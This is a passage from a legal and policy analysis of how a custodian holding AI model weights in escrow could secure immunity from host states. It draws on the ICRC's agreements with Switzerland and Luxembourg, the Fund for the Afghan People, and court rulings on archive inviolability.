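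A test based on control could create a problem for an escrow agent. Buchan and Tsagourias list the ability to access, modify, delete or transfer data as examples of control. A careful developer would encrypt the weights and give the agent only part of the key, so that none of the agent's employees could run or leak the model. The agent could still delete or transfer the encrypted file, but could not read it or usefully change it. A prosecutor might therefore argue that the agent does not control the weights. Raab-Gray and Marelli think control need not be exclusive, which helps the agent, but better security would still weaken its legal position. A clause that covers everything the agent holds avoids this problem.

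### Whether a model counts as an archive

A host could also argue that an archive clause does not cover weights. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), a case about a leaked diplomatic cable, Lord Mance quoted two descriptions of an archive. Eileen Denza, an authority on diplomatic law, would include "all physical items storing information", which clearly covers a drive full of weights. In a diplomatic handbook edited by Ivor Roberts, she and Joanne Foakes refer to information or records "in words or pictures", and weights are neither. Lord Mance accepted both descriptions and had no reason to choose between them, since a cable fits either.

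The purpose of the clause is also open to dispute. Archives are inviolable to keep an organisation's information confidential, and a court might hold that this protects the organisation's own records but not a company's trade secrets. The agent's best reply is that its only function is safekeeping, so a deposited model is as much a part of its official work as a prisoner's letter is part of the ICRC's. Raab-Gray and Marelli support this reading. They explain, drawing on a commentary on the UN conventions, that archives include information an organisation has collected or received from others.

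Weights that a company still owns would therefore probably count as the custodian's archive if the custodian's mandate includes keeping them. But an escrow agent should not leave that question to a court, especially when the agent can copy wording that removes most of the doubt.

The protocol that Switzerland and the ICRC signed on 27 November 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021, added such wording to Article 4. Inviolability now extends to documents and data entrusted to the ICRC within its humanitarian mandate, and to those for which the ICRC is responsible. This applies to both physical and digital data, regardless of who holds, hosts or processes them on the ICRC's behalf. The wording therefore covers both deposits from others and files on a contractor's servers.

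In *Switzerland and ICRC adapt to the challenges of digitalisation* (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2020), Corinne Cicéron Bühler, who headed the ministry's international law directorate, said that the 1993 agreement no longer let the ICRC meet the challenges it faced and that the revised version could serve as a template for its agreements with other countries. The revision was the first in 27 years, so a new body should not assume that it can correct poor wording later.

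An escrow agent would have to replace the reference to a humanitarian mandate with one to its own mandate, and the wording could matter a great deal. If the agent also sold ordinary backup storage to a start-up, the start-up's files might fall outside the mandate, and a host that wanted to stop a release could claim that the disputed deposit did as well. The agent could reduce this risk by keeping a register of deposits and asking the host to accept an entry as proof that a file belongs to the archive.

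However well the agreement with the host is drafted, the developer remains subject to its own courts. If the developer went bankrupt, its liquidator could ask a court to make it demand the weights back. The order would bind only the developer, not the escrow agent, but it would be effective if the escrow contract let the developer withdraw its deposit at will. The escrow contract therefore has to rule out withdrawal, because the agreement with the host cannot.

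### When documents leave the archive

The International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation based in London, collapsed in the 1980s with debts it could not pay. In a lawsuit between two trading companies, both sides wanted to use documents that had come from the Council. The Council intervened and argued that its archives were inviolable. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on the objection in December 1987 in *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*.

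One side's barrister argued that inviolability restrains only the host's government and courts, so that even a thief could use a stolen document as evidence. Lord Bridge rejected this, reasoning that inviolability was meant to protect the privacy of official communications and that a court would defeat this purpose if it let someone benefit from violating that privacy. But the House of Lords limited the protection to cases in which the recipient knew that the disclosure was unauthorised. The Council lost on most of the documents because the people who supplied them had its actual or apparent authority.

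A weight custodian could lose protection in the same way. If its technical director gave a copy of a model to an outside auditor, that copy might no longer be part of the archive. Under the 2020 protocol, the copy would remain inviolable if the auditor was working for the custodian, but a copy held by an inspector working for the beneficiary would not be protected. The safest practice is to have inspectors examine the weights where they are stored and never send them copies.

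The *Bancoult* case shows that two copies of one document can have different legal status. Chagos islanders challenging a marine reserve around the islands wanted to use as evidence a cable from the American embassy in London that WikiLeaks had obtained and newspapers had published. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the cable was admissible partly because the leaked copy had probably come from the State Department or another office that had received it, rather than from the embassy's own archive. Publication by the press was a separate reason to admit it.

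Likewise, the custodian's immunity would cover only its own copy of the weights. The developer's original would remain subject to American law. After a release, the beneficiary's copy would also be outside the archive, so a court in the beneficiary's country could order its seizure.

Both rulings concerned evidence in English courts, and judges in Geneva or Luxembourg need not follow them. But Raab-Gray and Marelli use *Bancoult* to interpret the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg, so a custodian should expect a host's lawyers to cite these rulings too. Those lawyers would also find a possible exception there, in Lord Mance's discussion of a 1946 Canadian case. The court in that case used papers a defector had stolen from the Soviet embassy to convict a man of passing secrets to the embassy. It reasoned that a state's right to self-preservation could override inviolability. Lord Mance called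 the decision controversial, but a government that regards advanced models as a security matter would find the reasoning attractive.

### The agreement between the ICRC and Luxembourg

The ICRC chose Luxembourg for its Delegation for Cyberspace. The Luxembourg government said in 2022 that the delegation would have an office and leased space in a data centre rated Tier IV, the highest reliability grade in a common industry classification. The government wanted to strengthen the country's reputation as a safe place for data, and noted that several European institutions and international organisations already used such centres there.

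The agreement needed parliamentary approval, and the government submitted the bill on 7 November 2022. Raab-Gray and Marelli write that the agreement entered into force on 5 September 2023, which is also the date of the law approving it. The delegation has since become the ICRC's Global Cyber Hub. Neither Raab-Gray and Marelli nor the government's memorandum describes a working archive in the leased space, and the memorandum lists the delegation's tasks as research, development and testing. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence of what a host will sign than of how such a site works in practice.

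Article 1 defines the building, the machines and their contents separately:

- The data centre is the part of a facility that the ICRC leases from Luxembourg or rents from a local company to host its data.
- The equipment and licences include servers, racks, routers, cables, virtual machines and private networks.
- The data and information systems are the software and data on that equipment.

Later articles protect each of these separately. If a lawyer found a gap in the protection of a rented server, for example, the files on it would still be protected as part of the archives.

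Under Article 5 bis, no administrative, judicial, military or police official may enter the ICRC's part of the data centre without the approval of its authorised representative. Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or other emergency that requires immediate protective measures. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that this exception is justified because many customers share a data centre and ICRC staff may not be there when a fire starts. The agreement allows no such presumption for the ICRC's ordinary premises. An emergency would be a convenient pretext for entering the premises of a custodian of weights, so the custodian could ask that firefighters enter with an escort and that nobody remove or connect to any equipment.

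Article 5 quater treats the equipment needed to run the data centre as the ICRC's assets and makes it immune from every form of legal process. Raab-Gray and Marelli conclude that this also applies to rented equipment. On that reading, a bank that had lent money to the owner of a rented server could not seize the server while the ICRC was using it. A custodian would want the same rule, but it should still rent a separate area with dedicated servers. On a shared cloud service, its files might count as archives, but the provider's building would probably not count as its premises.

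Luxembourg also promised not to interfere with the ICRC's premises, assets or archives "by cyber means". The agreement does not define the phrase, but Raab-Gray and Marelli take it to cover remote access, disruption, alteration and surveillance by the state. The explicit promise makes it much harder for a host's intelligence service to argue that "inviolable" protects only physical premises and paper files, though it does not make an intrusion easier to detect.

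Article 11 requires Luxembourg to warn the ICRC if it learns of a hostile cyber operation against the ICRC's systems. It does not require Luxembourg to stop the operation, and Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that too much reliance on the host could damage the ICRC's independence. As evidence of the risk of attack, they cite a UN report of a 170% rise in malicious activity against the organisation's partner agencies between 2022 and 2023.

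Article 5 ter also obliges Luxembourg to protect the ICRC's data centre to the same standard as its own, but only if the government provides the site. A custodian would have to choose between better protection against outsiders and greater distance from the host. Its users would fear the host most, so a commercial site with the custodian's own guards seems the better choice.

Article 6 of the Luxembourg agreement forbids the state to interfere with the archives by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action, which covers more than searches. A court that forbade an escrow agent to release a file would be interfering with the archive by judicial action, even if no one accessed the server. A developer would answer that such an order restrains the agent's conduct and does not interfere with the archive. Article 7 also bars interception of data in transit, which would protect a file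 while the agent was releasing it. The Swiss agreements do not list forms of interference with the archives, so an agent in Geneva would depend more on its immunity from legal process.

### Requests from other governments

Article 10 deals with a problem that earlier agreements did not foresee. The CLOUD Act, which the United States passed in 2018, permits agreements under which one country's authorities can order a service provider in the other country to hand over a customer's data without going through the provider's government. Raab-Gray and Marelli count two such agreements, with the United Kingdom and Australia. The provider may be ordered to keep the request secret, in which case the customer would not know to invoke its immunity.

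Luxembourg therefore committed to expressly excluding the ICRC's data from any agreement of this kind that it makes. A weight custodian would need the same commitment, because a foreign prosecutor would probably approach the data centre operator first.

The promise has two gaps. First, it covers only agreements that Luxembourg negotiates, but the Treasury gets Swift's European data under an agreement with the European Union. A custodian in an EU country would want its host to promise at least to press the EU for the same exclusion. Second, the CLOUD Act obliges American providers to produce data they control, wherever they store it. A custodian should therefore avoid renting from an American company, whatever its agreement with the host says.

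People need similar protection, since the operator's technicians may be able to access the files. The Luxembourg agreement treats anyone who provides services to the ICRC under contract as an expert, including employees of a company the ICRC hires. Experts cannot be arrested or made to testify over their official acts. Since 2021, ICRC staff and experts in Switzerland have also been exempt from contributing in any other way to legal proceedings about their work. That wording could protect an engineer whom a judge ordered to hand over a decryption key.

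### How a depositor could use the exceptions

Under the Luxembourg agreement, the ICRC is immune from legal process unless it waives its immunity in writing in a particular case. The Swiss agreements add exceptions for counterclaims, traffic accidents, the seizure of staff salaries and certain arbitral awards, and the ICRC's Swiss agreement also excludes disputes with its staff and pension fund from immunity. A developer that regretted its deposit could try to use several of these exceptions.

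The developer's most promising option would be a counterclaim. If the agent sued the developer over unpaid fees or a missing update, the developer could bring any claim directly related to that lawsuit. It might argue that the escrow contract was void and ask the court to order the return of the weights. The court still could not have the archive searched, because the archive clause contains no exceptions, but it could rule against the agent. An agent can avoid this problem by collecting fees in advance and taking disputes to arbitration, so that it never has to sue.

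The exception for arbitral awards covers only awards in disputes between the organisation and Switzerland. A developer that won a commercial arbitration against the agent could not use it, and would have to persuade the Swiss government to bring a case of its own.

Developers might therefore ask for a wider exception before they deposit anything. A second Tin Council case, *Maclaine Watson & Co Ltd v. International Tin Council (No 2)*, shows a possible risk of granting one. A creditor with an arbitral award asked the English courts to make the Council disclose its assets. The High Court ordered disclosure, and the Court of Appeal upheld the order in April 1988. For a weight custodian, disclosing a list of its servers and their locations would be a serious security risk. The custodian could accept enforcement of monetary awards against a separate bank account, and exclude the weights, the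 equipment and any information about where they are.

The Global Fund's text makes its assets immune from seizure except in cases where the Fund has no immunity from legal process, which include traffic accidents. Under the same clause, someone injured by an escrow agent's van could in theory have a server seized to pay the damages, though insurance makes this unlikely. The ICRC's asset clause lacks this exception, so it is the better model.

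### Who should be able to waive immunity

A waiver would give the developer more than any other exception, and the developer can demand one before it hands over the weights. Both Swiss agreements refer to a waiver in a specific case, and the Luxembourg agreement refers to one in a particular case. This wording suggests that a general waiver signed years before any dispute would not be valid, but the developer could argue that its own contract is a specific case. A new agreement should remove the ambiguity by allowing a waiver only after a dispute has arisen.

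The ICRC's president and the Global Fund's executive director can each waive their organisation's immunity or delegate the power to do so. In Luxembourg, the ICRC alone judges whether a waiver would harm its interests. One official can act quickly, and this arrangement works for an organisation deciding about its own affairs.

An escrow agent holds weights for two parties who may want opposite things. If its director alone could waive immunity, a developer or government that wanted to block a release would need to persuade or intimidate only one person. The director should therefore have this power only for ordinary matters such as accidents, suppliers and staff disputes. A waiver that affects a deposit should require a board decision and written consent from both the depositor and the beneficiary. The host should agree that its courts will treat any waiver that doesn't meet these rules as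 void.

This would give each party a veto, even over a justified lawsuit against the agent. A depositor whose weights leaked through the agent's carelessness could not sue unless the beneficiary agreed, so the escrow contract would have to give the depositor independent arbitration and compensation instead. Police investigating a theft by an employee would also need evidence, so the board should be free to give them access logs and camera recordings, but not the weights, without anyone's consent.

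### Data embassies

Much of the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg comes from Luxembourg's June 2017 agreement with Estonia. That agreement allowed Estonia to keep government data in a Luxembourg data centre, an arrangement known as a data embassy. Raab-Gray and Marelli trace several of the ICRC's clauses to it, including the definitions of data and equipment, the standard for guarding the site and the protection of equipment.

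An escrow agent can copy Estonia's wording, but it would need a different legal basis for immunity. Estonia is a state storing its own data, and states owe each other immunity because they are legal equals. An organisation's immunity rests on its function, so an escrow agent would have to show why escrow requires each clause.

A beneficiary government might propose to keep the weights in its own data embassy. This would protect them well from the host, but the beneficiary could open the deposit before the agreed conditions were met. The parties could prevent this by storing the encrypted file in the data embassy and leaving the decryption key with the escrow agent. The beneficiary could not read the file without the key, and the host still could not lawfully take it. The agent would then need much narrower immunity, covering only the key and the people who guard it.

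Saudi Arabia has considered extending the model to private customers. In April 2025, its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which foreign governments and some companies could keep data in the kingdom under a foreign state's law. Before relying on the Hub Law, a custodian would have to confirm that it is in force, and in what form. Even then, the data would be subject to the foreign state's courts instead of Saudi Arabia's, and an escrow agent needs protection from both.

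### Clauses for a custodian of weights

The table lists the clauses a weight custodian should ask for. "ICRC–Switzerland" refers to the 1993 agreement as amended by the 2020 protocol.

| Subject | What the clause should provide | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited data | The archives include all data that others entrust to the agent, whoever owns them and whether or not the agent can decrypt them | ICRC–Switzerland, Article 4, for entrusted data; none for model weights by name |
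| Outside hosting | The same protection applies to data that a contractor holds for the agent | ICRC–Switzerland, Article 4 |
| Register | An entry in the agent's register proves that a file belongs to the archives | None; the British foreign secretary's certificate is the nearest equivalent |
| Equipment | Rented machines count as the agent's assets | ICRC–Luxembourg, Article 5 quater |
| Entry | Officials need consent to enter the data centre | ICRC–Luxembourg, Article 5 bis |
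| Emergencies | Rescuers have an escort and may not remove or connect to equipment | None |
| Cyber interference | The host does not access, copy, alter or monitor the agent's systems | ICRC–Luxembourg, Articles 4 and 6 |
| Cyber threats | The host warns the agent of attacks it learns about | ICRC–Luxembourg, Article 11 |
| Orders about a deposit | No court or regulator may order the agent to withhold, alter or delete it | ICRC–Luxembourg, Article 6, in general terms; none that mentions a release |
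| Transmission | The agent may encrypt its communications and send drives in sealed bags, and the host may not intercept them | ICRC–Luxembourg, Article 7 |
| Export | Export restrictions do not apply to a release | ICRC–Luxembourg, Article 14, for goods and materials; none for a file sent over a network |
| Foreign requests | The host excludes the agent's data from its data-exchange treaties | ICRC–Luxembourg, Article 10; none for treaties made by the European Union |
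| Staff and contractors | Nobody may compel them to testify or to surrender a key | ICRC–Switzerland, Article 11, and ICRC–Luxembourg, Articles 16 and 16 bis; none that mentions keys |
| Lawsuits | Staff and accident victims can sue, but cannot seize equipment or deposits | ICRC–Switzerland, Article 5 |
| Waiver | A waiver affecting a deposit needs the consent of the board, the depositor and the beneficiary | None |
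| End of the agreement | The host hands over archives and equipment only to the agent's representative | ICRC–Luxembourg, Article 26 |

The agent can support most of these requests by pointing to a government that has already signed something similar. The clauses on orders and exports will be the hardest to obtain. Luxembourg risked little by exempting the ICRC from export restrictions, since the exemption helps the ICRC move relief supplies and office equipment. An escrow agent would be asking its host to give up control over exports of a powerful technology before anyone knew which model would be sent or which country would receive it.

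A host that refused might agree instead to approve each beneficiary when the deposit was made. It could not object again when the release fell due unless it showed that the beneficiary's circumstances had changed in a way the agreement defined. The beneficiary would know from the start whether the host objected, and could look for another custodian while the developer was still willing to deposit.

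## The Fund for the Afghan People: a foundation holding contested assets under immunity

Switzerland has at least once granted immunity to a private foundation whose main task is to hold an asset that others claim. The Fund for the Afghan People (Afghan Fund) holds part of the foreign reserves of Afghanistan's central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank, until that bank meets certain conditions. Its work is closer to that of a weight escrow agent than the Medicines Patent Pool's is, although the Pool resembles such an agent in the people it deals with.

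### How the money reached Geneva

When the Taliban took power in August 2021, about $7 billion of Afghan reserves were in the United States, most of it at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The US government froze the money. Swissinfo's *How a portion of Afghanistan’s foreign reserves ended up in Geneva* describes two competing claims to it. The Taliban wanted the reserves returned to the central bank, which they now controlled. Some families of people killed on 11 September 2001 wanted the money as compensation, because in 2012 a US court had found the Taliban and other defendants liable for $6 billion.

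The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, SIGAR (2024), explains how half of the money left the account. In February 2022 the Treasury licensed the transfer of up to $3.5 billion to a separate entity for the benefit of the Afghan people. Someone with authority over the account still had to order the transfer, but the United States recognised no Afghan government. In such cases, Section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act lets the secretary of state certify who may give instructions. The State Department certified two economists: Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, a former governor of the central bank, and Shah Mehrabi, a professor in Maryland who sits on the bank's Supreme Council.

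According to Swissinfo, a judge also allowed the move, and nobody challenged it in court. The United States then asked Switzerland for help because of its experience with awkward financial arrangements, such as a payment channel for humanitarian trade with Iran. William Byrd of the United States Institute of Peace told Swissinfo that an account in Switzerland was "much less vulnerable to litigation in the US".

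### Four trustees, each with a veto

The foundation dates from September 2022. Its original trustees were Ahady, Mehrabi, the US ambassador Scott Miller and the Swiss diplomat Alexandra Baumann. Ahady and Mehrabi were its formal co-founders, but the two governments designed it. Since the State Department had picked both Afghans, the United States in effect chose three of the four trustees.

Under its articles, the Fund exists to "receive, protect, preserve, and disburse" its assets for the Afghan people. Officials ruled out humanitarian aid and had in mind payments that a central bank would normally make or support, such as settling Afghanistan's international arrears, paying for electricity imports or printing banknotes. The money is in an account in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which the world's central banks own. According to SIGAR, the BIS would do its own review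 before any payment.

Every disbursement needs a unanimous vote, although a trustee may abstain without blocking it. The trustees can change this rule, but only unanimously. At their first meeting, described in the *Readout of Fund for the Afghan People Board Meeting* (2022), they agreed in principle that the Afghan trustees would initially chair the board together. This made the Afghans' role more visible, but the American trustee could still veto any disbursement.

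The US Treasury and State Department set four conditions for returning the money to the central bank:

- It must demonstrate independence from political influence.
- It must have adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist financing.
- It must accept monitoring by a reputable third party.
- A third party must assess its needs.

SIGAR thought these conditions too vague for Congress to judge whether the bank had met them. It questioned how the bank could be independent when senior Taliban leaders under sanctions held its top three posts. A USAID-funded assessment in March 2023 found weaknesses in the bank's financial controls, but the Treasury called it preliminary and said another was needed. Release terms this vague would be dangerous in a weight escrow, because whoever interprets them could postpone the release indefinitely. The United States can do this alone in the Afghan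 Fund's case, because its trustee can refuse to vote for a return.

### What the Swiss agreement protects

The Swiss Federal Council approved an agreement on the Fund's immunities on 15 December 2023, and it took effect on 1 February 2024. In *Federal Council signs agreement on privileges and immunities* (2024), the Council says that through the agreement it recognises the Fund's international significance and ensures "the protection and preservation of the fund's assets in Switzerland". This is encouraging for other custodians, because the Council presents safekeeping itself as a reason for immunity.

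The official French text, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse et le «Fund for the Afghan People»* (2024), cites no article of the Host State Act. Article 26 of the Act, reprinted by the legal database Omnilex, gives the government a general power to conclude such agreements but does not show which category of beneficiary the Fund belongs to. The Fund has immunity from lawsuits, which quasi-governmental organisations cannot receive under the Host State Ordinance, so the government presumably treated it as an international institution or an "other international body". The latter, an exceptional category, seems likelier because a foundation with four trustees is not structured much like an intergovernmental organisation.

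Article 3 makes the Fund's property, archives, documents and correspondence inviolable wherever they are. It covers physical and digital documents and, like the Global Fund's agreement, data media that the foundation owns or possesses. It lacks the ICRC's newer language on data that contractors hold.

Under Article 4, the Fund is immune from criminal, civil and administrative proceedings in the course of its activities, and from enforcement. The immunity applies whoever brings the claim, so American families with judgments against the Taliban could not have a Swiss court seize the Fund's money, and the Afghan central bank could not sue in Geneva to recover it. The five exceptions to this immunity closely follow those in the Global Fund's agreement.

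Article 8 lets the Fund receive, hold, convert and transfer money freely, in Switzerland and abroad. Immunity from seizure would be of limited use to the Fund if Switzerland could still block a payment to Kabul. A weight custodian would need a comparable clause covering the export of weights.

Article 5 of the agreement would suit a weight custodian less well. It obliges the Fund to waive its immunity when a court hears allegations of serious human rights violations and needs documents or data in the Fund's possession to safeguard the victim's rights. For a financial foundation, this means bank records and minutes. But model weights are also data, and a person harmed by a government's use of a model might want experts to examine it. A custodian that accepted this clause should limit it to records about the deposit, excluding the weights themselves.

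The agreement also has no provision for inviolable premises, and it gives immunity to the trustees but not to ordinary employees. These omissions matter little for the Fund because its money is held at the BIS and its staff is tiny. A custodian of AI weights would need protection for its premises and its engineers.

Article 12 adds that nothing in the agreement affects Switzerland's international obligations. If Switzerland later joined a treaty restricting transfers of advanced models, it could argue that the treaty took priority over a custodian's promise to release one. Article 15 reserves the government's power to take any measures necessary for Swiss security. The government must contact the Fund as soon as circumstances permit to agree on how to protect the Fund's interests, but it may act before they agree.

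The Fund received the reserves in 2022 and held them for at least thirteen months without immunity of its own. The risk may have been smaller than it looks, because the BIS is an international organisation and its immunities may have covered the account. Switzerland also had a diplomat on the board and little reason to attack its own project. A private escrow agent would have neither advantage, so a developer should wait until the agreement granting immunity is in force before depositing anything.

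### The Taliban's objection

The Taliban rejected the arrangement at once. Their spokesman Zabihullah Mujahid accused the United States of usurping the assets of the Afghan people, according to TRT World's *Taliban accuses US of 'invading' on Afghan properties*. The foreign ministry in Kabul threatened fines and bans for anyone who helped spend the reserves for humanitarian or other purposes. Another spokesman, Suhail Shaheen, argued in TRT World's *US sets up Afghan Fund in Geneva to manage $3.5B* that the reserves belonged to the Afghan people and that a unilateral decision about them was illegal unless the central bank agreed. The Taliban were open to outside supervision but wanted to keep authority over how the money was used.

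The founders agreed that the money belonged to the Afghan people but denied that the Taliban could speak for them. In a letter to the central bank, the US deputy treasury secretary Wally Adeyemo wrote that no institution in Afghanistan could guarantee that the money would benefit only the Afghan people. Baumann told Swissinfo that the bank "in its current form is not a fit place for this money". Byrd said that under US law, a country's reserves do not belong to a government that the United States does not recognise.

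This is a good reason not to give the money to the Taliban, but a weaker one for how the trustees were chosen. Tom West, the State Department's representative for Afghanistan, publicly conceded that choosing the two Afghans had not been "an open and democratic process". SIGAR also found that a previous employer had dismissed one of them for allegedly misrepresenting his credentials, and the department had not known. The department disputed SIGAR's criticism of its vetting but gave few details of the other candidates or how it had compared them.

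A weight escrow would be less vulnerable to this objection if the developer deposited its own model voluntarily. But it would face the same difficulty if the beneficiary's government changed. For example, if a military junta overthrew an elected government that was entitled to a model, the custodian would have to decide who now represented the beneficiary. Swiss immunity would protect the custodian from a lawsuit over that choice, but it wouldn't make the choice more legitimate. The escrow contract should name the person or body that decides, preferably one that neither the developer nor its government appoints.

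### No payments to Afghanistan

The Fund has preserved the money but has not yet spent any of it for the benefit of Afghans. SIGAR reported no such payments as of September 2023, though a small amount of interest had been set aside for running costs. Ahady told the inspectors that the board had been less active than expected but had largely achieved its aim of preserving the assets. TRT World's *Afghanistan's foreign assets remain frozen as people continue to suffer* cites a source close to the discussions who blamed disagreement among the trustees. The source said all four wanted to leave the original $3.5 billion alone but could not agree how to spend even the interest.

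In January 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2025) suggested that the administration and Congress consider returning the money to the "custody and control" of the US government. The suggestion was not binding, and a law passed in December 2024 required SIGAR to close at the end of January 2026. Nothing in the Fund's later statements indicates that Washington acted on the suggestion. The Afghan Fund's website now lists Jonathan Greenstein, a US Treasury official, as the American trustee and Ambassador Leitner as the Swiss one. Ahady and Mehrabi remain trustees.

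Even if the US government tried to recover the money, its trustee could not order a transfer alone. But the other trustees may be easier to influence than the Fund's Swiss immunity suggests, because their personal immunity applies only in Switzerland. Mehrabi works in Maryland. He and Ahady signed the Swiss agreement in Washington, and the board met there in June 2026. An American court or agency could pressure them without taking any action in Geneva. An escrow agent that feared the developer's government should therefore make sure the people who can approve or block a release live and meet outside that government's country.

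The board has also worked slowly. At its ninth meeting, in June 2025, it planned to meet again that autumn (Afghan Fund, 2025), but the tenth meeting did not take place until 16 June 2026. The trustees then approved a disbursement policy and a conflict-of-interest policy, which completed the Fund's internal controls (Afghan Fund, 2026). SIGAR had pointed out in January 2024 that the articles did not define a conflict of interest, although Mehrabi also sat on the governing body of the bank that hoped to receive the money.

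The Fund held $3.94 billion at the end of 2024 and $4.11 billion a year later. In July 2026 Ahady put the total at $4.2 billion and said none of the assets had been spent, according to Ariana News' *Afghanistan’s Swiss fund grows to $4.2 billion* (2026). Niland (2026), in *Do Afghan lives matter?*, urged the Fund's board to recapitalise the central bank, arguing that failed policies were hurting women and girls in particular. In November the Taliban's economy minister was still asking the United Nations to help release the reserves, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves* (2026).

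The half that stayed in New York is a rough comparison. It too remains unspent. Ahady says two US courts have ruled in Afghanistan's favour, but the case continues. Rahmati (2026), in *31 US States Back 9/11 Victims Seeking $3.5 Billion*, reports that 31 states now support the claimants. On 16 November the Supreme Court asked the US solicitor general for an opinion on the dispute, according to Lyskawa (2026), in *Justices Seek SG's View On $3.5B In Frozen Afghan Assets*. The Geneva half does not depend on the outcome in the same way, probably more because the money left the United States early than because of the Swiss immunity, which came later and which no claimant appears to have tested.

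### Money and weights

Money is easier to guard than weights because nobody can copy it. If someone removed a billion dollars from the Fund's account, the balance would fall and the auditors would notice. The Fund could then demand the money back, through arbitration if Switzerland had taken it.

Delay also affects money and model weights differently. The Fund's assets grew by about 17% between its founding and the end of 2025, so when the board could not agree, Afghans were unable to use the money, but it was not lost. A model deposited in 2022 would be of little use today. The trustees could also discuss spending the interest and keeping the principal, whereas a custodian of weights can hardly release a useful fraction of a model.

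Government participation helped the Fund obtain immunity, but a board like the Fund's would defeat the purpose of many weight escrows, because its American trustee could veto a release. Requiring unanimity makes sense when a wrongful payment is the worst outcome. An escrow agent must also avoid releasing weights late or not at all, so it could require unanimity for changing the rules and let an independent tribunal decide, by a fixed deadline, whether the event that triggers release has occurred.

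## How a host state can withdraw protection

A host state can usually end immunity without giving a reason. The notice it must give ranges from none in the United States to two years in Switzerland. A host state can also act against a custodian while the agreement is still in force, which the custodian may find harder to foresee.

### Revocation and notice

A US president can withdraw protection fastest. Section 1 of the *International Organizations Immunities Act* (1945) lets the president revoke an organisation's designation "at any time", for abuse of its immunities or "for any other reason". The section requires no notice, hearing or wind-up period. The president can also withdraw a single protection, such as the inviolability of archives.

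The special statutes for the ICRC, IUCN and the Global Fund apply the Act on its usual conditions, so the president can still revoke these bodies' immunity. An escrow agent might therefore spend years persuading Congress to pass a similar statute and then lose its immunity through one executive order.

Under Article 26 of Luxembourg's agreement with the ICRC, published by the Chambre des Députés, either party may terminate on at least six months' written notice. Switzerland's agreements with the ICRC and the Global Fund require two years' notice. Its agreement with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also requires two years and can end only at the close of a calendar year, though the parties can agree on a shorter notice period. The Swiss Federal Council accepted a two-year notice period in its 1976 tax agreement with the airline association IATA. A new applicant in Switzerland can therefore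 reasonably expect two years' notice, whether it receives narrow or full protection.

The table shows when protection would end if each host gave notice on 1 January 2027.

| Grant | Notice | Protection ends | Security clause | Who names the third arbitrator if the sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US designation | None | 1 January 2027 | Not needed, since the president can revoke at once | No arbitration under the Act |
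| ICRC and Luxembourg | Six months | 1 July 2027 | None | President of the International Court of Justice |
| ICRC and Switzerland, 1993 text | Two years | 1 January 2029 | None | President of the International Court of Justice |
| Global Fund and Switzerland | Two years | 1 January 2029 | Article 27 | President of the International Court of Justice |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and Switzerland | Two years, to the end of a calendar year | 31 December 2029 | Article 7 | President of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court |

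A notice dated 1 January 2027 would probably give the Centre almost an extra year, because it comes one day too late to run for two full years before the end of 2028.

An escrow agent could copy its files to another country within days, but obtaining immunity there would take much longer. The ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg entered into force 15 months after it was signed, and the Global Fund signed its agreement with Switzerland 18 months after asking for immunity. Six months' notice would therefore probably leave a gap in protection, while two years might be just enough. An agent should have an agreement with a second host in force before it needs one.

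Two years is also long enough for most deposited models to become outdated. But a developer might stop updating its deposit as soon as the host gave notice, so the beneficiary could be left with an old model well before the immunity ended.

Either side can end the agreement by giving notice. If developers gained control of the escrow agent's board, they could do so and expose every deposit to the local courts. This would have the same effect as a general waiver of immunity, so the agent's statutes should require depositors and beneficiaries to consent before the agent takes either step.

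### Accusations of abuse

Switzerland might try to avoid the two-year wait by accusing a custodian of abuse. Article 31 of the Swiss Host State Act requires the Federal Council to monitor how beneficiaries use their immunities and to take the necessary measures if it finds abuse. Where appropriate, the Council may rescind the agreement or revoke the immunities. The Act does not define abuse or specify whether a rescission must respect the notice period in the agreement.

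A custodian would argue that the host state must respect its immunity until the agreement ends. The Global Fund's agreement obliges the Fund to help prevent abuse, but does not make abuse a ground for ending the agreement early. Under international law, a state normally cannot excuse a breach of its promises by citing its own statutes. An arbitral tribunal might well accept this argument, but the government could declare the immunity over and send in the police long before the tribunal met.

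The vagueness of the word "abuse" is a bigger problem for an escrow agent than for most organisations. A health fund might abuse its privileges by reselling cars it had imported duty-free, which is easy to recognise and avoid. But a government could accuse an escrow agent of abuse for sending a model to a country the government considered dangerous, even if the escrow contract required the release. The agent should ask for a clause stating that a release under the contract is not an abuse. It should also ask for a written warning of any other breach and time to correct it.

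Article 31 also lets the Federal Council authorise the foreign ministry to revoke one person's immunity. If the ministry revoked the immunity of the engineer who held the decryption key, a court could question that engineer, though the archives would remain inviolable.

Parliament would probably have no say in a decision to withdraw protection. The Staatspolitische Kommission des Ständerates (2017), a committee of the Swiss upper house, noted that the question of who may terminate treaties had mattered little in practice, because Switzerland had never terminated an important one. The Federal Council claimed the power to terminate treaties. According to Bühlmann, the committee rejected that claim in May 2018 and adopted a bill that would apply the rules for concluding a treaty to ending it as well. Even under the committee's rule, the Federal Council could end an escrow agent's status agreement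 alone, because it can conclude one alone.

### Measures while the agreement remains in force

Article 27 of the Global Fund's agreement is a security clause like the one in the Afghan Fund's agreement. It allows the Federal Council to take "the precautions necessary for the security of Switzerland". Switzerland must seek the Global Fund's agreement only on the steps that protect the organisation's interests, so it does not need the Global Fund's consent to the precaution itself.

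The agreement with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue contains a similar clause, but the ICRC's 1993 agreement and its agreement with Luxembourg do not. A host without such a clause could still plead necessity under general international law, but it would have to show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. That is much harder than calling a measure a necessary precaution.

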